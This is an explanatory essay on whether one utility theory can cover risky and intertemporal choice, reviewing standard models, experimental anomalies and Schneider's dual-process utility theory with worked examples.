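# Can one utility theory explain both risky and intertemporal choice? Dual-process models and the experiments that test them

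## What would a single theory of risky and intertemporal choice have to be?

Economists and psychologists have long studied two kinds of choice. In a risky choice, the options have stated probabilities and pay out immediately, such as $50 for certain or a coin toss for $120. In an intertemporal choice, every outcome is certain but the options pay out at different times, such as $50 today or $60 in a year. Each has its own standard model and experiments, and the two literatures were largely separate for most of the twentieth century.

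Decisions outside the laboratory often involve both risk and delay. Economist Mark Schneider's *A Dual System Model of Risk and Time Preferences* (2018) lists several: saving for retirement when future income is uncertain, buying a warranty, starting a long project that may fail, and giving up an addiction for later health. Insurance and much of medicine also combine the two. A patient who agrees to an operation, for example, accepts pain now for a chance of better years later. Researchers call these risky intertemporal choices, meaning that their options can differ in amount, probability and delay. Predicting such choices requires either one theory that covers both risk and delay, or two theories and a rule for combining them.

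People have long suspected that risky and intertemporal choice are related. The Scottish economist John Rae, whose 1834 book made intertemporal choice a subject of its own, thought that dangerous lives made people spend: "Sailors and soldiers are prodigals." By the middle of the next century, economists had combined such psychological influences into a single number, the discount rate (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002, *Time Discounting and Time Preference*).

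### The standard model

For risk, the standard is expected utility, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in 1944. A person turns each possible amount into subjective value with a value function u(x), also known as a utility function, multiplies each value by its probability, and adds up:

EU = p₁ × u(x₁) + p₂ × u(x₂) + …

Suppose a person's u(x) is the square root of x. Then $50 for certain is worth 7.07, and a coin toss for $120 is worth half of 10.95, or 5.48. This person takes the $50, even though the toss pays $60 on average. The caution comes entirely from the curvature of u. Each extra dollar adds less value than the one before, so the chance of $120 does not make up for the chance of nothing.

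Discounted utility does for dates what expected utility does for odds. Paul Samuelson introduced it in a five-page article in 1937. The value of a series of payments is again a sum, but now each payment shrinks by a constant factor δ for every period of waiting:

DU = u(x₀) + δ × u(x₁) + δ² × u(x₂) + …

If δ is 0.9 a year, $60 in a year is worth 0.9 × 7.75, or 6.97, slightly less than the 7.07 that $50 is worth today. Because the rate is constant, the passing of time alone never changes such a person's preference. Samuelson thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a sum of this kind, but economists adopted the formula almost at once. Frederick and colleagues attribute this to its simplicity and its resemblance to compound interest.

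Multiplying the two together gives discounted expected utility, in which a chance p of getting x after a delay t is worth p × δᵗ × u(x). A coin toss for $120 that pays out in a year is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 10.95 = 4.93, the same as $24.30 today for certain. *Eliciting Utility Curvature in Time Preference* (Cheung, 2019) traces the model back at least to the economist Edmund Phelps in 1962.

The curvature of a single u now has to represent two preferences. Under risk, it represents a preference for payoffs that vary little across outcomes. Over time, it represents a preference for payoffs spread evenly across dates. This is awkward because someone could easily dislike gambles and still be content to receive a year's pay in one lump sum. Cheung quotes the economist Weil, who called the tie between the two preferences a "purely mechanical restriction". Schneider adds that under discounted expected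 utility, delay never changes a person's attitude to risk and risk never changes a person's patience, and that experiments contradict both predictions.

### Three repairs

Researchers corrected the theories of risky and intertemporal choice separately. *Exploring the Concept of Utility* (Luckman, Donkin and Newell, 2015) presents the usual corrections side by side in convenient notation.

The value function can be written as a power, v(x) = xᵃ. At a = 1 value is a straight line, so $100 is worth twice as much as $50, and below 1 each extra dollar adds less value than the last. Expected utility has always allowed for this, but studies of delay have often left it out. Cheung (2024), in *Time Preference*, illustrates the problem with apples. A person who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow may dislike waiting, or may not get much out of a second apple. The same problem arises with money.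 If someone finds $50 today and $100 in a year equally good, and value is a straight line, then a year's wait halves the value of money, which is a discount rate of 100 percent. If a is 0.5, $100 is worth only 1.41 times as much as $50, so the wait reduces the value by 29 percent and the discount rate is 41 percent. The same choice now makes the person look far more patient. So anyone who measures patience needs to assume something about the value of money, even in an experiment with no gambles.

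The repair on the side of risk is a probability weighting function, a rule w(p) that turns a stated probability into the weight it gets in the decision. Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, derived a form with one parameter from axioms about preference:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)ʳ), with r between 0 and 1

As r approaches 1, w(p) approaches p and the model reduces to expected utility. When r is below 1, the function overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones, switching at a probability of 1/e, about 0.37, whatever r is. At r = 0.65, a 1 percent chance gets a weight of 6.7 percent, an even chance gets 45 percent and a 99 percent chance gets 95 percent. Prelec's intuition is that certainty and a coin toss feel very different, while one chance in a million and two chances in a million feel the same.

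For delay, psychologists mostly replace the constant discount rate with a hyperbolic discount function, d(t) = 1/(1 + ht), where d(t) is the share of its value that an outcome keeps after a wait of t. If t is measured in months and h is 0.1, the first month of waiting reduces the value by 9 percent, while the thirteenth reduces what remains by only 4 percent. Someone who discounts this way and has a linear value function prefers $100 today to $108 in a month, but prefers $108 in thirteen months to $100 in twelve. Economists more often use a quasi-hyperbolic version, in which only an immediate reward gets extra weight and each later period reduces the value by the same share.

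### Gambles with two prizes, and people who waver

Applying w to each probability separately goes wrong when a gamble has two prizes, as Diecidue and Wakker (2001) explain in *On the Intuition of Rank-Dependent Utility*. If r = 0.65, the value function is linear, and a coin toss pays $100 on heads and $99 on tails, each side gets a weight of 0.455. The weights add up to only 0.91, so the toss is valued at about $90.50. Nobody should value it that low, because it always pays at least $99.

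Rank-dependent weighting, which John Quiggin introduced in the early 1980s, removes the absurdity. The better prize gets w(p) and the worse prize gets whatever is left:

V = w(p) × v(high) + [1 − w(p)] × v(low)

The toss is now worth about $99.45. Prelec interprets the formula as a guarantee of at least the low prize plus a weighted chance of the extra. The weight on a prize therefore depends on its rank as well as its probability. Diecidue and Wakker imagine a pessimist with equal chances of 30, 20 and 10, who might give half of the total weight to the 10, a third to the 20 and a sixth to the 30. If the 20 is changed to 0, the 10 gets less weight because it is no longer the worst outcome. Prelec's curve gives extra weight to the outcomes at both extremes, so the same person can sensibly buy a lottery ticket and an insurance policy. Cumulative prospect theory, the best-known descriptive model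 of risky choice, weights prizes by rank in this way. For a gamble with one prize and otherwise nothing, it reduces to w(p) × v(x).

All of these formulas pick a winner with certainty, and people are not like that. Stott (2006), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory's Functional Menagerie*, gathers eight papers in which participants faced the same pair of gambles more than once, and typically changed their answer 10 to 30 percent of the time. Modellers therefore add a choice function, a rule that turns the difference in value between two options into a probability of choosing one of them. The logit form is the usual one:

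P(choose option 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ε(V₁ − V₂)))

A person choosing between two options of equal value picks each 50 percent of the time. A lower ε makes choices noisier. If the values differ by one unit, the person picks the higher-valued option 73 percent of the time when ε is 1 and 55 percent of the time when ε is 0.2.

Stott fitted 256 combinations of value, weighting and choice functions to people's choices among 90 pairs of gambles. The power function, Prelec's one-parameter curve and the logit rule did best together, so Luckman and colleagues adopted that set. Stott also found that the best choice for each function depended on the other two. The parameter estimates depend on one another too. The difference in value between $50 and $100 is 50 units when the exponent a is 1 and about 3 units when a is 0.5, so an estimate of how noisy a person's choices are depends on an estimate of how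 curved that person's value function is.

### Three claims that go by the name of "one theory"

Put the repaired parts together, and an option that pays x with probability p after a delay t is worth

V = w(p) × d(t) × v(x)

A separable model multiplies the utility of each outcome by a probability weight w(p) and a discount factor d(t). Discounted expected utility is the simplest example. The model reduces to a model of gambles when there is no delay, because d(t) equals 1, and to a model of dated payments when there is no risk, because w(p) equals 1. Schneider's dual-process utility theory also uses one formula for all these choices, but it averages a fast, intuitive valuation (System 1) with a slow, calculating one (System 2), so the formula is no longer a single product.

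The claim that one theory covers both kinds of choice may mean any of three things. The most modest is that one value function serves both, so that a person's a is the same for gambles as for delays. Even this is disputed. Cheung's 2019 experiment found that value functions were much closer to straight over time than under risk, and that the two were not correlated within individuals. Luckman and colleagues, however, found that one curve was enough for a little over half of their 101 participants. If the two curves differ, it is unclear which applies to an outcome that is both risky and delayed, and Luckman and colleagues suggest that such outcomes might need a third.

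A stronger claim is the special-case assumption, which treats a purely risky choice as a risky intertemporal choice with the delay set to zero, and a purely intertemporal choice as one with the probability set to one. One formula, with one set of parameters, should then fit all of a person's choices. This assumption can fail even if the value function is shared. Fidanoski, Dixit and Ortmann (2025), in *Risky Intertemporal Choices Have A Common Value Function*, repeated a 2018 experiment by the New South Wales psychologists and found that individual participants had a common value function but separate choice functions for risk and for delay. In the notation above, a is the same and ε is not. For example, people might choose an option valued one unit higher 73 percent of the time when comparing gambles but only 55 percent of the time when comparing payment dates, which leaves it unclear which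 figure applies to a choice between a gamble and a delayed payment. The finding held whether participants earned a flat fee or were paid for a randomly drawn choice, but it shifted with the prior assumptions in the statistical analysis, so it is not very secure. One could also reasonably reply that noise is not part of valuation and that V itself still has the special-case form, but experimenters have to infer V from choices.

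The most ambitious claim is about the mind: that the same mental process produces both kinds of choice. A formula that fits both does not establish this, and a little algebra shows why. Option 1 has the larger product w × d × v exactly when

ln(v₁/v₂) + ln(w₁/w₂) + ln(d₁/d₂) > 0

A person can choose between two options without giving either one an overall value. They can compare amounts with amounts, odds with odds and delays with delays, then add up the three relative advantages. Psychologists call this attribute comparison. In utility comparison, a person values each option as a whole and picks the one with the higher value. Leaving noise aside, the two procedures always lead to the same choice. A person could therefore use one for gambles and the other for dated payments, and the special-case assumption would still describe every choice.

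Some evidence suggests that one formula can fit both kinds of choice without describing how people make them. In the doctoral thesis *Choosing to gamble and/or wait*, Luckman reports that a common model beat separate models of risky and intertemporal choices. Yet when participants chose between a risky option and a delayed option that they had earlier judged to be worth the same, they tended to take the delayed one. If they were comparing utilities, they should have had no preference. This is evidence against utility comparison, but people could still be using a single process in both domains if they compare attributes instead.

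We can tell the procedures apart by how prizes and delays affect the noise in choices. Suppose the value function is a power function and the discount rate is constant. If the logit rule acts on the difference between overall values, multiplying every prize by ten widens any gap and makes choices more consistent, while adding the same delay to both options narrows the gap and pushes choices towards 50–50. If the rule acts on the sum of relative advantages, neither change affects choices, because the ratios stay the same. With a hyperbolic discount function, a common delay can also change the ratio of the two discount factors, so only the change in prizes gives a clean test.

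## Which patterns of choice must a single theory reproduce?

Experiments have found many choices that contradict expected utility and discounted utility. Some of these anomalies take the same form in risky and intertemporal choice. Others run in opposite directions, or appear only when an option is both risky and delayed, and these are hard for a single theory to explain.

### Anomalies that match

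In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to imagine choosing between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80 percent chance of 4,000. Eighty percent took the certain sum. When Kahneman and Tversky divided both probabilities by four, 65 percent chose a 20 percent chance of 4,000 over a 25 percent chance of 3,000. Economists call this reversal the common ratio effect. Expected utility theory cannot explain it, because dividing both probabilities by four also divides both expected utilities by four, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

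The common difference effect is the counterpart over time of the common ratio effect in risky choice. Keren and Roelofsma (1995), in *Immediacy and Certainty in Intertemporal Choice*, offered people 100 guilders now or 110 guilders in four weeks, and 82 percent took the 100. When both payments were delayed by another 26 weeks, only 37 percent did. A constant discount rate cannot explain this, because the extra 26 weeks shrink both values by the same factor.

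*Decision Making Over Time and Under Uncertainty* (Prelec and Loewenstein, 1991) matches the violations of expected utility one to one with those of discounted utility. This made a common theory look feasible, and a separable model can produce both effects. With a linear value function and Prelec's weighting curve at r = 0.65, an 80 percent chance gets 69 percent of the weight of certainty, so the gamble on 4,000 is worth about 2,740, less than the sure 3,000. But a 20 percent chance gets 88 percent of the weight of a 25 percent chance, so the gamble on 4,000 now has the higher value. For the guilders, a hyperbolic discount function with h = 0.05 a week is enough. A four-week wait reduces value by 17 percent if it starts today but by only 8 percent if it starts in week 26, and the extra 10 guilders just make up for the smaller loss.

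### Stakes that push in opposite directions

People are more patient when more money is at stake, a pattern called the magnitude effect. In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much they would want in a year in place of a sum now. Frederick and colleagues report that people wanted $60 in place of $15, $350 in place of $250 and $4,000 in place of $3,000, which implies annual discount rates of 139, 34 and 29 percent. Researchers have also found the effect for medical treatments, job choices, vacations and restaurant tips, though not in rats, according to the review *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes*. Its size is less certain. In experiments with a representative sample of Danish adults, the effect was far smaller than earlier studies had suggested, and it vanished when both payments were delayed.

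With gambles, larger stakes make people more cautious. In a standard illustration from Schneider, someone prefers a 1 percent chance of $100 to a sure $1, but prefers a sure $100 to a 1 percent chance of $10,000. The economist Harry Markowitz described this pattern in 1952. It is called the peanuts effect, from the idea that people gamble when they are only playing for peanuts.

To see why the two effects collide, suppose a person faces the same amounts in both domains, $1 against $2 and then $100 against $200. The larger prize in each pair either comes with a 50 percent chance or arrives in a year. In a separable model the peanuts effect means that

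v(1)/v(2) < w(0.5) but v(100)/v(200) > w(0.5)

while the magnitude effect means that

v(1)/v(2) > d(1 year) but v(100)/v(200) < d(1 year)

The peanuts effect therefore requires v(100)/v(200) to be larger than v(1)/v(2), and the magnitude effect requires it to be smaller. No value function can meet both requirements, whatever w and d are. The power function, which most modellers use, meets neither, because doubling a prize always multiplies its value by the same factor.

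The psychologists Leonard Green and Joel Myerson found the same conflict by a different route. They measure how much immediate, certain money people would accept in place of a delayed or uncertain reward, and fit one family of curves to both:

value = A/(1 + kD)ˢ for a delay D, and value = A/(1 + hΘ)ˢ for a risk

Here A is the amount and Θ is the odds against winning, so a 25 percent chance has a Θ of 3. The curves fit data on both delay and risk, which suggests that the two work alike. But when Green, Myerson and Paweł Ostaszewski varied the amount in 1999, people discounted larger delayed rewards less steeply than smaller ones, and larger uncertain rewards more steeply. If risk were just another kind of delay, the amount should have had the same effect in both cases.

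The peanuts effect is the weaker of the two findings because it seems to appear only when stakes differ greatly. Bethany Weber and Gretchen Chapman found it in 2005 when stakes rose a hundredfold, and Myerson and colleagues found it with a 200-fold range. An eightfold increase produced no peanuts effect among American undergraduates, although the same students discounted the larger delayed sum less steeply. This is still a problem for a shared value function, because if the shape of v made the students more patient with larger sums, it should also have made them more willing to gamble for them, and they were not. Prelec and Loewenstein suggested that the fear of disappointment, which grows with the prize, offsets the value function under risk.

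### Choices that are both risky and delayed

In the experiments below, people chose between options that shared one feature, and the experimenters then changed that feature for both options at once.

| Option A | Option B | Shared feature | Chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 guilders now | 110 guilders in 4 weeks | certainty | 82% |
| 50% chance of 100 guilders now | 50% chance of 110 guilders in 4 weeks | 50% odds | 39% |
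| €9 now | 80% chance of €12 now | no delay | 58% |
| €9 in 3 months | 80% chance of €12 in 3 months | 3-month delay | 43% |
| €100 in 1 month | 90% chance of €100 now | €100 prize | 81% |
| €5 in 1 month | 90% chance of €5 now | €5 prize | 43% |

The guilder choices are again from Keren and Roelofsma, who gave the certain and risky versions to different groups. Making both payments uncertain had roughly the same effect as 26 weeks of extra delay, and most people were willing to wait. The choices between €9 and €12 are from *Common Ratio Using Delay* (2010) by Manel Baucells and Franz Heukamp. Adding the same delay to both options made people more willing to gamble, much as dividing both probabilities by the same number does. Baucells and Heukamp later built a theory on this trade-off between delay and probability in *Probability and Time Trade-Off* (2012). The choices between equal prizes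 are from earlier work by Baucells and colleagues and show an effect called subendurance. Most people would rather wait than take a risk when the prize is €100, but most would rather take the risk when it is €5.

All three results violate dimensional independence, the principle that a feature two options share should cancel out of the choice. A separable model always obeys it. Write out the guilder choices:

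- For certain: v(100) > d(4 weeks) × v(110)
- At 50 percent: w(0.5) × v(100) < w(0.5) × d(4 weeks) × v(110)

Dividing both sides of the 50 percent inequality by w(0.5) gives the opposite of the inequality for certain payments. Dividing by d(3 months) produces the same contradiction for the €9 and €12 options. In the subendurance choices, the value of the prize, v, cancels, so the €100 choice requires d(1 month) > w(0.9) and the €5 choice requires the reverse.

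Choosing different curves does not resolve the conflict over stakes, because the argument never uses their shapes. Subendurance is what one would expect if larger stakes made people both more patient and more cautious, and in a single-product model the value function cancels out of the choices that test it. A model that fits these choices therefore cannot be a single product. Schneider's model averages two products, which have no common factor to cancel.

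Under the logit rule, halving the probability of both options brings their values closer together, so noise could move the share choosing the 100 guilders from 82 percent towards 50, but not past it to 39. Even a mixed population, in which a patient minority had much stronger preferences than everyone else, could not produce so large a shift. The move from 58 to 43 percent is smaller and would be much weaker evidence on its own.

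Other experiments have found similar patterns. *Risk in Time* (Epper and Fehr-Duda, 2023) lists seven studies, the earliest from 1973, in which people tolerated more risk when the gamble was further in the future, and four in which they were more patient with risky payoffs than with certain ones. One of the four, by Weber and Chapman (2005), only partly replicated Keren and Roelofsma's results. Epper and Fehr-Duda also cite a 2009 experiment by Ayşe Öncüler and Selçuk Onay in which people tolerated more risk when they accounted for the delay before the odds than when they did the reverse. In a separable model the order makes no difference, because w × d equals d × w.

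An interaction between risk and delay can be consistent with a separable model. Białaszek, Marcowski and Cox (2020), in *Comparison of multiplicative and additive hyperbolic and hyperboloid discounting models*, had Polish students choose between an immediate sum and 1,500 zloty (about $430) at 25 combinations of delay and probability. Delay reduced the value of the prize by a larger amount when the odds were good than when they were poor. A separable model predicts this because a delay removes the same proportion of the value whatever the odds, and cancellation depends only on proportions. If a delay takes off a fifth, a sure 1,500 zloty loses 300, while an even chance worth 750 today loses 150. An additive model would deduct 300 in both cases. Multiplicative models fitted the students' answers better, but the study tested only additive and multiplicative models, so another kind might fit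 better than both.

### Uncertain dates and spread-out risks

Two more findings contradict discounted expected utility but are less of a problem for related theories. The first is that people often prefer a prize on a certain date to the same prize on an uncertain date with the same average delay. Discounted expected utility implies the opposite preference. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, a prize in exactly two years keeps 81 percent of its value, while a coin toss between getting it now and getting it in four years keeps (1 + 0.656)/2, or 83 percent. Pan (2022) explains in *Risk and Intertemporal Preferences over Time Lotteries* that any convex discount function has the same implication. A convex function falls quickly at first and more slowly later, as the hyperbolic one does.

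People mostly prefer a fixed payment date to an uncertain one. Onay and Öncüler found this in 2007 among 146 managers, and in a laboratory experiment by DeJarnette and colleagues (2020), most of the 196 participants chose the fixed date in most of the questions. But in a 2003 survey of business owners and managers by Chesson and Viscusi, the majority took the uncertain date. Chan and Toyoizumi (2025) point out in *An anticipated surprise-hazard framework for risky intertemporal choices* that the aversion to uncertain dates weakens, or even reverses, when the chance of early payment is very small. Ikink, Roelofs and Figner (2023) found that people disliked dates with unknown odds when delays were short and preferred them when delays were long.

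Rank-dependent weighting can reproduce most of this. With Prelec's r at 0.5, the early date in the coin toss gets a weight of 0.435 instead of 0.5, so the toss is worth 80.6 percent of the prize, just below the 81 percent for the fixed date. But a 5 percent chance of immediate payment gets a weight of 0.177. A gamble that combines this chance with a 95 percent chance of payment in a little over two years has the same average wait but is worth 84 percent of the prize, so the person takes it.

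If a coin toss decides which of two prizes arrives on which of two dates, it seems natural to want the larger prize paired with the earlier date. It also seems natural that adding the same delay to two payments should never make anyone less patient. DeJarnette and colleagues proved, for a family of models that includes rank-dependent utility, that anyone who obeys both rules can never strictly prefer a payment on a fixed date to an even chance of receiving it earlier or later by the same amount of time. Pan extends a local version of this result to a wider class of models and proposes giving up the second rule. Some experiments support this proposal, finding that people became less patient when a short delay was added to both payments.

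The other finding is that people like to spread risks over time. Suppose one coin toss pays $100 today and $100 next year on heads, and nothing on tails, while a second pays $100 today on heads and $100 next year on tails. Under discounted expected utility, both are worth half of v(100) plus half of δ × v(100), so a person should not care which one they get. Schneider cites experiments by Andersen and colleagues (2011) and by Miao and Zhong (2015) in which people preferred to diversify across dates. A weighting function that gives an even chance less than half the total weight also favours the toss that always pays something.

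### Does risk make people more patient or less?

Keren and Roelofsma's result that uncertainty makes people more willing to wait is the best known of the interactions and the most disputed. In a doctoral dissertation, *Intertemporal choice under uncertainty*, Öncüler (1999) concluded the reverse, that people discount outcomes that are both risky and delayed more heavily than either effect alone would predict.

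Studies disagree about whether risk makes people more or less patient. Suppose someone would sell a 50 percent chance of $100 now for $45, and a sure $100 in a year for $80. If the value function is linear or a power function, any separable model predicts a price of $36 for a 50 percent chance of $100 in a year, which is 80 percent of $45. A higher price means that risk has made the person more patient, and a lower price means less patient. Chan and Toyoizumi count three studies in which risk lowered discounting (Stevenson, 1992; Keren and Roelofsma, 1995; Ventre and colleagues, 2025) and three in which it raised discounting (Öncüler, 2000; Sun and Li, 2010; Blackburn and El-Deredy, 2013).

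Findings are also mixed on whether present bias, the extra weight people give to immediate outcomes, persists under risk. *Measuring Time and Risk Preferences in an Integrated Framework* (Abdellaoui, Kemel and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which people chose from lists of payments. Present bias persisted under risk, contrary to some earlier psychology studies. In *Temptation* (Reddinger, 2025), it nearly disappeared. Workers divided thirty to fifty minutes of tedious tasks between two weeks, choosing either two days ahead or when the work was imminent. The estimated present-bias factor, where 1 means no bias, was 0.281 when the choice was certain to take effect and 0.895 when it had a 10 percent chance of doing so. This supports Keren and Roelofsma, with real work instead of hypothetical guilders. The difference could instead arise because people take less care over a choice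 that will probably never count. But if the effect is genuine, it matters for the many experiments that pay out one randomly drawn choice, because a reward described as immediate and certain is then not very certain and may not be very tempting.

Chan and Toyoizumi offer a way to reconcile the two sets of three studies. Participants priced each option in the studies where risk raised discounting, and rated options or chose between them in the studies where it lowered discounting. Pricing is harder, so people may simplify by combining the stated odds with their general sense that a delayed reward might never arrive. This explanation was fitted to known results from only six studies. The Polish students' answers also don't quite fit it. They arrived at something like a price through a series of choices, yet the additive models, in which risk makes people proportionally less patient, fitted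 worse.

If the explanation is right, it is a problem for more than the separable model. A utility theory gives each option one value, which should determine both the price a person names and the option they choose. No formula for V, whether it describes one system or two, could then make the same person more patient in one task than in the other unless V depended on how the experimenter asked the question.

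## How does dual-process utility theory combine two systems?

Schneider's dual-process utility theory adds two products together, which lets it violate dimensional independence. Schneider set out the model in a working paper, *Dual Process Utility Theory* (2016), then revised and retitled it in 2018. Neither version seems to have appeared in a journal, since Schneider's *Curriculum Vitae*, with entries up to 2025, doesn't include them among the published articles. It does list a three-page note on a similar subject, *Temptation-biased preferences for risk and time* (2020).

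### The formula

The model applies to any lottery over streams of dated payments, and gives each option two values. System 1, which also covers emotional reactions, has discounted rank-dependent utility:

V₁ = sum over streams of: decision weight × [u₁(x₀) + δ₁ × u₁(x₁) + δ₁² × u₁(x₂) + …]

System 2 has discounted expected utility, so the stated probabilities replace the decision weights:

V₂ = sum over streams of: probability × [u₂(x₀) + δ₂ × u₂(x₁) + δ₂² × u₂(x₂) + …]

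The person's overall value is a weighted average of the two:

V = (1 − θ) × V₁ + θ × V₂, with θ between 0 and 1

System 1 is less patient than System 2, so δ₁ is smaller than δ₂. In the 2016 version, u₁ is also more curved than u₂.

The decision weights come from ranking whole streams by their discounted utility under System 1, then applying w to that ranking as if the streams were prizes in an ordinary gamble. If a coin toss pays $100 today on heads and $100 in a year on tails, heads is the better outcome because System 1 discounts later payments. With Prelec's curve at r = 0.65, heads gets a weight of 0.455 and tails gets 0.545. If u₁ is the square root and δ₁ is 0.9, V₁ is 0.455 × 10 + 0.545 × 9, or about 9.45.

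Schneider gives System 2 the standard model because it resembles the rational agent of economics. One argument for putting probability weighting in System 1 comes from an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in which people distorted probabilities more when the outcomes aroused strong feelings. Kahneman also later described the main features of prospect theory as "operating characteristics of System 1".

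In most applications Schneider simplifies further and assumes that System 2 neither dislikes risk nor discounts. V₂ is then just the expected total payment in money. A single payment x that arrives with probability p after a delay t is worth

V = (1 − θ) × δᵗ × w(p) × u(x) + θ × p × x

where δ and u now belong to System 1 alone. With Prelec's curve, this adds two parameters to discounted expected utility, r and θ.

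In the earlier choice between $50 for certain and a coin toss for $120, both paid immediately, the same square root and weighting curve give a V₁ of 7.07 for the $50 and 4.98 for the toss. V₂ is 50 for the $50 and 60 for the toss. At θ = 0.1, the totals are 11.36 and 10.48, so the person takes the $50. At θ = 0.2, they are 15.66 and 15.99, so the person takes the toss. The person switches at a θ of about 0.173.

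It isn't obvious that System 2 should be risk neutral or perfectly patient. Schneider notes that other modellers find risk neutrality natural for a calculating system, but expected utility doesn't require it, and someone who calculates carefully might still refuse to bet their house at fair odds. On time, Schneider cites a tradition, going back at least to the economist Roy Harrod in 1948, that regards pure impatience as irrational. But if System 2 never discounts, delayed money has a minimum present value. With θ = 0.2 and a square-root u, a sure $100 is worth at least $67 today, however remote the date. This minimum disappears if System 2 discounts at all, and Schneider reports that the model's results hold as long as System 2 is more patient than System 1 and has a less curved utility function. It is probably best to treat these assumptions as a way to reduce the number of parameters.

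The 2016 version gives three interpretations of θ. It may measure how far a person is hard-wired to rely on System 2, it may be the probability that System 2 alone makes a given decision, or 1 − θ may measure a small departure from rational choice. These interpretations can predict different choices. When θ is 0.2, the person above takes the coin toss every time if V is an average, but if θ is a probability, the person takes the toss one time in five and the $50 otherwise.

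Schneider mostly uses the hard-wired interpretation and calls θ a person's "cognitive type". The 2016 version also calls it cognitive ability, which the 2018 version changes to thinking style. The change is sensible because someone can be good at calculation but seldom do it. The 2016 version also lets θ vary with the task, rising when people name a price and falling when a reward is tempting. This lets V depend on how an experimenter asks the question, but it also makes the model harder to refute.

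### Two selves in place of two citizens

Schneider's argument for averaging the two systems' values, rather than multiplying them or letting the stronger one win, comes from the theory of collective decisions. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered a society whose citizens all maximise expected utility. He showed that if the society also maximises expected utility, and prefers whatever all its citizens prefer, its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. Pivato and Tchouante (2024) call this the foundational result on collective decisions that are both rational and democratic. Ralph Keeney and Robert Nau adapted it in *A theorem for Bayesian group decisions* (2011), and Schneider replaces the group's members with two systems in one person.

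The theorem needs three assumptions:

1. V₁ and V₂ are both discounted expected utilities, each with its own utility function and discount factor.
2. The person as a whole maximises an expected utility, in which the utility of a payment may depend on its date in any way.
3. If V₁ and V₂ are both at least as high for plan f as for plan g, the person likes f at least as much. If one of them is strictly higher, the person strictly prefers f.

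Schneider refers readers to Keeney and Nau for the proof, which runs roughly as follows. If two plans have the same V₁ and the same V₂, assumption 3 applies in both directions, so the person must be indifferent between them. The person's own value V can therefore depend only on V₁ and V₂.

Now let a coin decide between two plans, one at the point (4, 60) and the other at (8, 40). All three values are expected utilities, so each one comes out exactly halfway. The mixture sits at (6, 50), and its V is halfway between the V of the two plans. The same reasoning works for any pair of plans and any odds. A function that behaves like this must be linear:

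V = a × V₁ + b × V₂ + a constant

By assumption 3, V rises whenever V₁ or V₂ rises and the other stays fixed, so a and b are both positive. Dropping the constant and dividing by a + b does not change any choices, and it gives V₁ a weight of 1 − θ and V₂ a weight of θ, where θ = b/(a + b).

A person therefore trades V₁ against V₂ at the same rate everywhere, but the theory doesn't specify that rate. The members of a group have to agree on their weights, while an experimenter has to estimate a single person's θ from their choices.

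The theorem does not cover the full model, because nonlinear probability weighting breaks the coin-toss step. If System 1's utility is linear and r is 0.65, an even chance of $100 has a V₁ of 45.5, not the halfway value of 50. A mixture no longer lies on the line between the plans it combines, so nothing forces V to be linear. Schneider cites Philippe Mongin and Marcus Pivato (2015) and Stéphane Zuber (2016), who concluded that "non-expected utility preferences cannot be aggregated consistently." In the 2016 version, Schneider infers that no axiomatic argument can produce the full model, but in the 2018 version says only that it is unclear whether one can. Both versions include the rank-dependent half of the formula as a postulate.

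This gap is larger than it may look. When w(p) equals p, the simplified formula becomes

V = p × [(1 − θ) × δᵗ × u(x) + θ × x]

Probability is now a common factor, so it cancels when two options have the same probability. The version of the model that the theorem supports therefore cannot explain why people became more patient when Keren and Roelofsma made both payments uncertain. It cannot explain the common ratio effect either, because assumption 2 requires people to obey expected utility. Delay and amount still interact inside the brackets, and several of the model's predictions depend only on that interaction. But the theorem justifies averaging the two systems' utilities only for people who obey expected utility, and Schneider extends the average by analogy to people who don't.

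### The size of θ depends on the units

The theorem gives a unique θ only once u₁ and u₂ are fixed, and a utility function has no natural unit. The arithmetic in the next three paragraphs is not in Schneider's papers, but it uses only the simplified formula.

Multiply System 1's u by 10. Every V₁ becomes ten times as large, so System 1 ranks all options exactly as before. The average does change, because System 1's numbers now loom larger in it. To keep the person's choices the same, the weight on System 2 has to rise relative to the weight on System 1 by the same factor of ten:

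θ′/(1 − θ′) = 10 × θ/(1 − θ)

A multiplier of k turns θ into θ′ = kθ/(1 − θ + kθ) without changing any of the person's choices. If k is 10, for example, a θ of 0.5 becomes 10/11, or about 0.91. By picking k, a modeller can turn any θ strictly between 0 and 1 into any other value in that range.

Even the unit of currency affects θ, because V₂ is an amount of money. Suppose u is the square root and a person's θ is 0.5 when the prizes are in dollars. Restating the prizes in cents multiplies V₂ by 100 but V₁ by only 10, so the same preferences now give a θ of 0.09. We can say that a person with a θ of 0.6 relies more on System 2 than a person with a θ of 0.4 only if we know that both values were measured on the same scale.

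Schneider briefly discusses the difficulty in 2016 and proposes normalising both utility functions to run from 0 to 1, but the 2018 revision leaves this passage out. Normalising works only if everyone's scale covers the same range of prizes. The person with a θ of 0.5 in dollars has a normalised θ of 0.91 if the top prize is $100, and 0.99 if it is $10,000. Two laboratories with different top prizes would therefore get different values of normalised θ for the same person.

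Changing the scale leaves a θ of 0 or 1 unchanged and keeps any other θ between 0 and 1. Predictions that require only a mixture of the two systems therefore do not depend on the scale, but the claim that people with higher θ do better on tests of reflection can be assessed only once the scale is fixed.

The same 2016 passage describes how to measure θ:

1. Offer immediate gambles with equal expected values. V₂ is the same for all of them, so the choices reveal System 1's u and w.
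2. Offer payments at different dates, again with equal expected values, to find δ.
3. Find two options with different expected values between which the person is indifferent, and solve for θ.

Someone indifferent between the $50 and the coin toss for $120 would have a θ of (7.07 − 4.98)/(7.07 − 4.98 + 60 − 50), or 0.173. Multiplying u by 10 would raise this to 0.68. The usual methods for measuring u adjust one prize until a person is indifferent, which generally changes the expected value, so experimenters would have to adapt them for the first step. Schneider draws a good test from the procedure: gambles and delayed payments should yield the same θ. The scale of u does not affect this test as long as the experimenter uses the same u for both.

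### Other models with two systems

Utility models with two systems existed before Schneider's, but most of them do not cover both risky and intertemporal choice.

| Model | Covers | How the two parts combine |
|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee (2010) | risk | weighted average |
| McClure and colleagues (2007) | time | two discount factors, one utility function |
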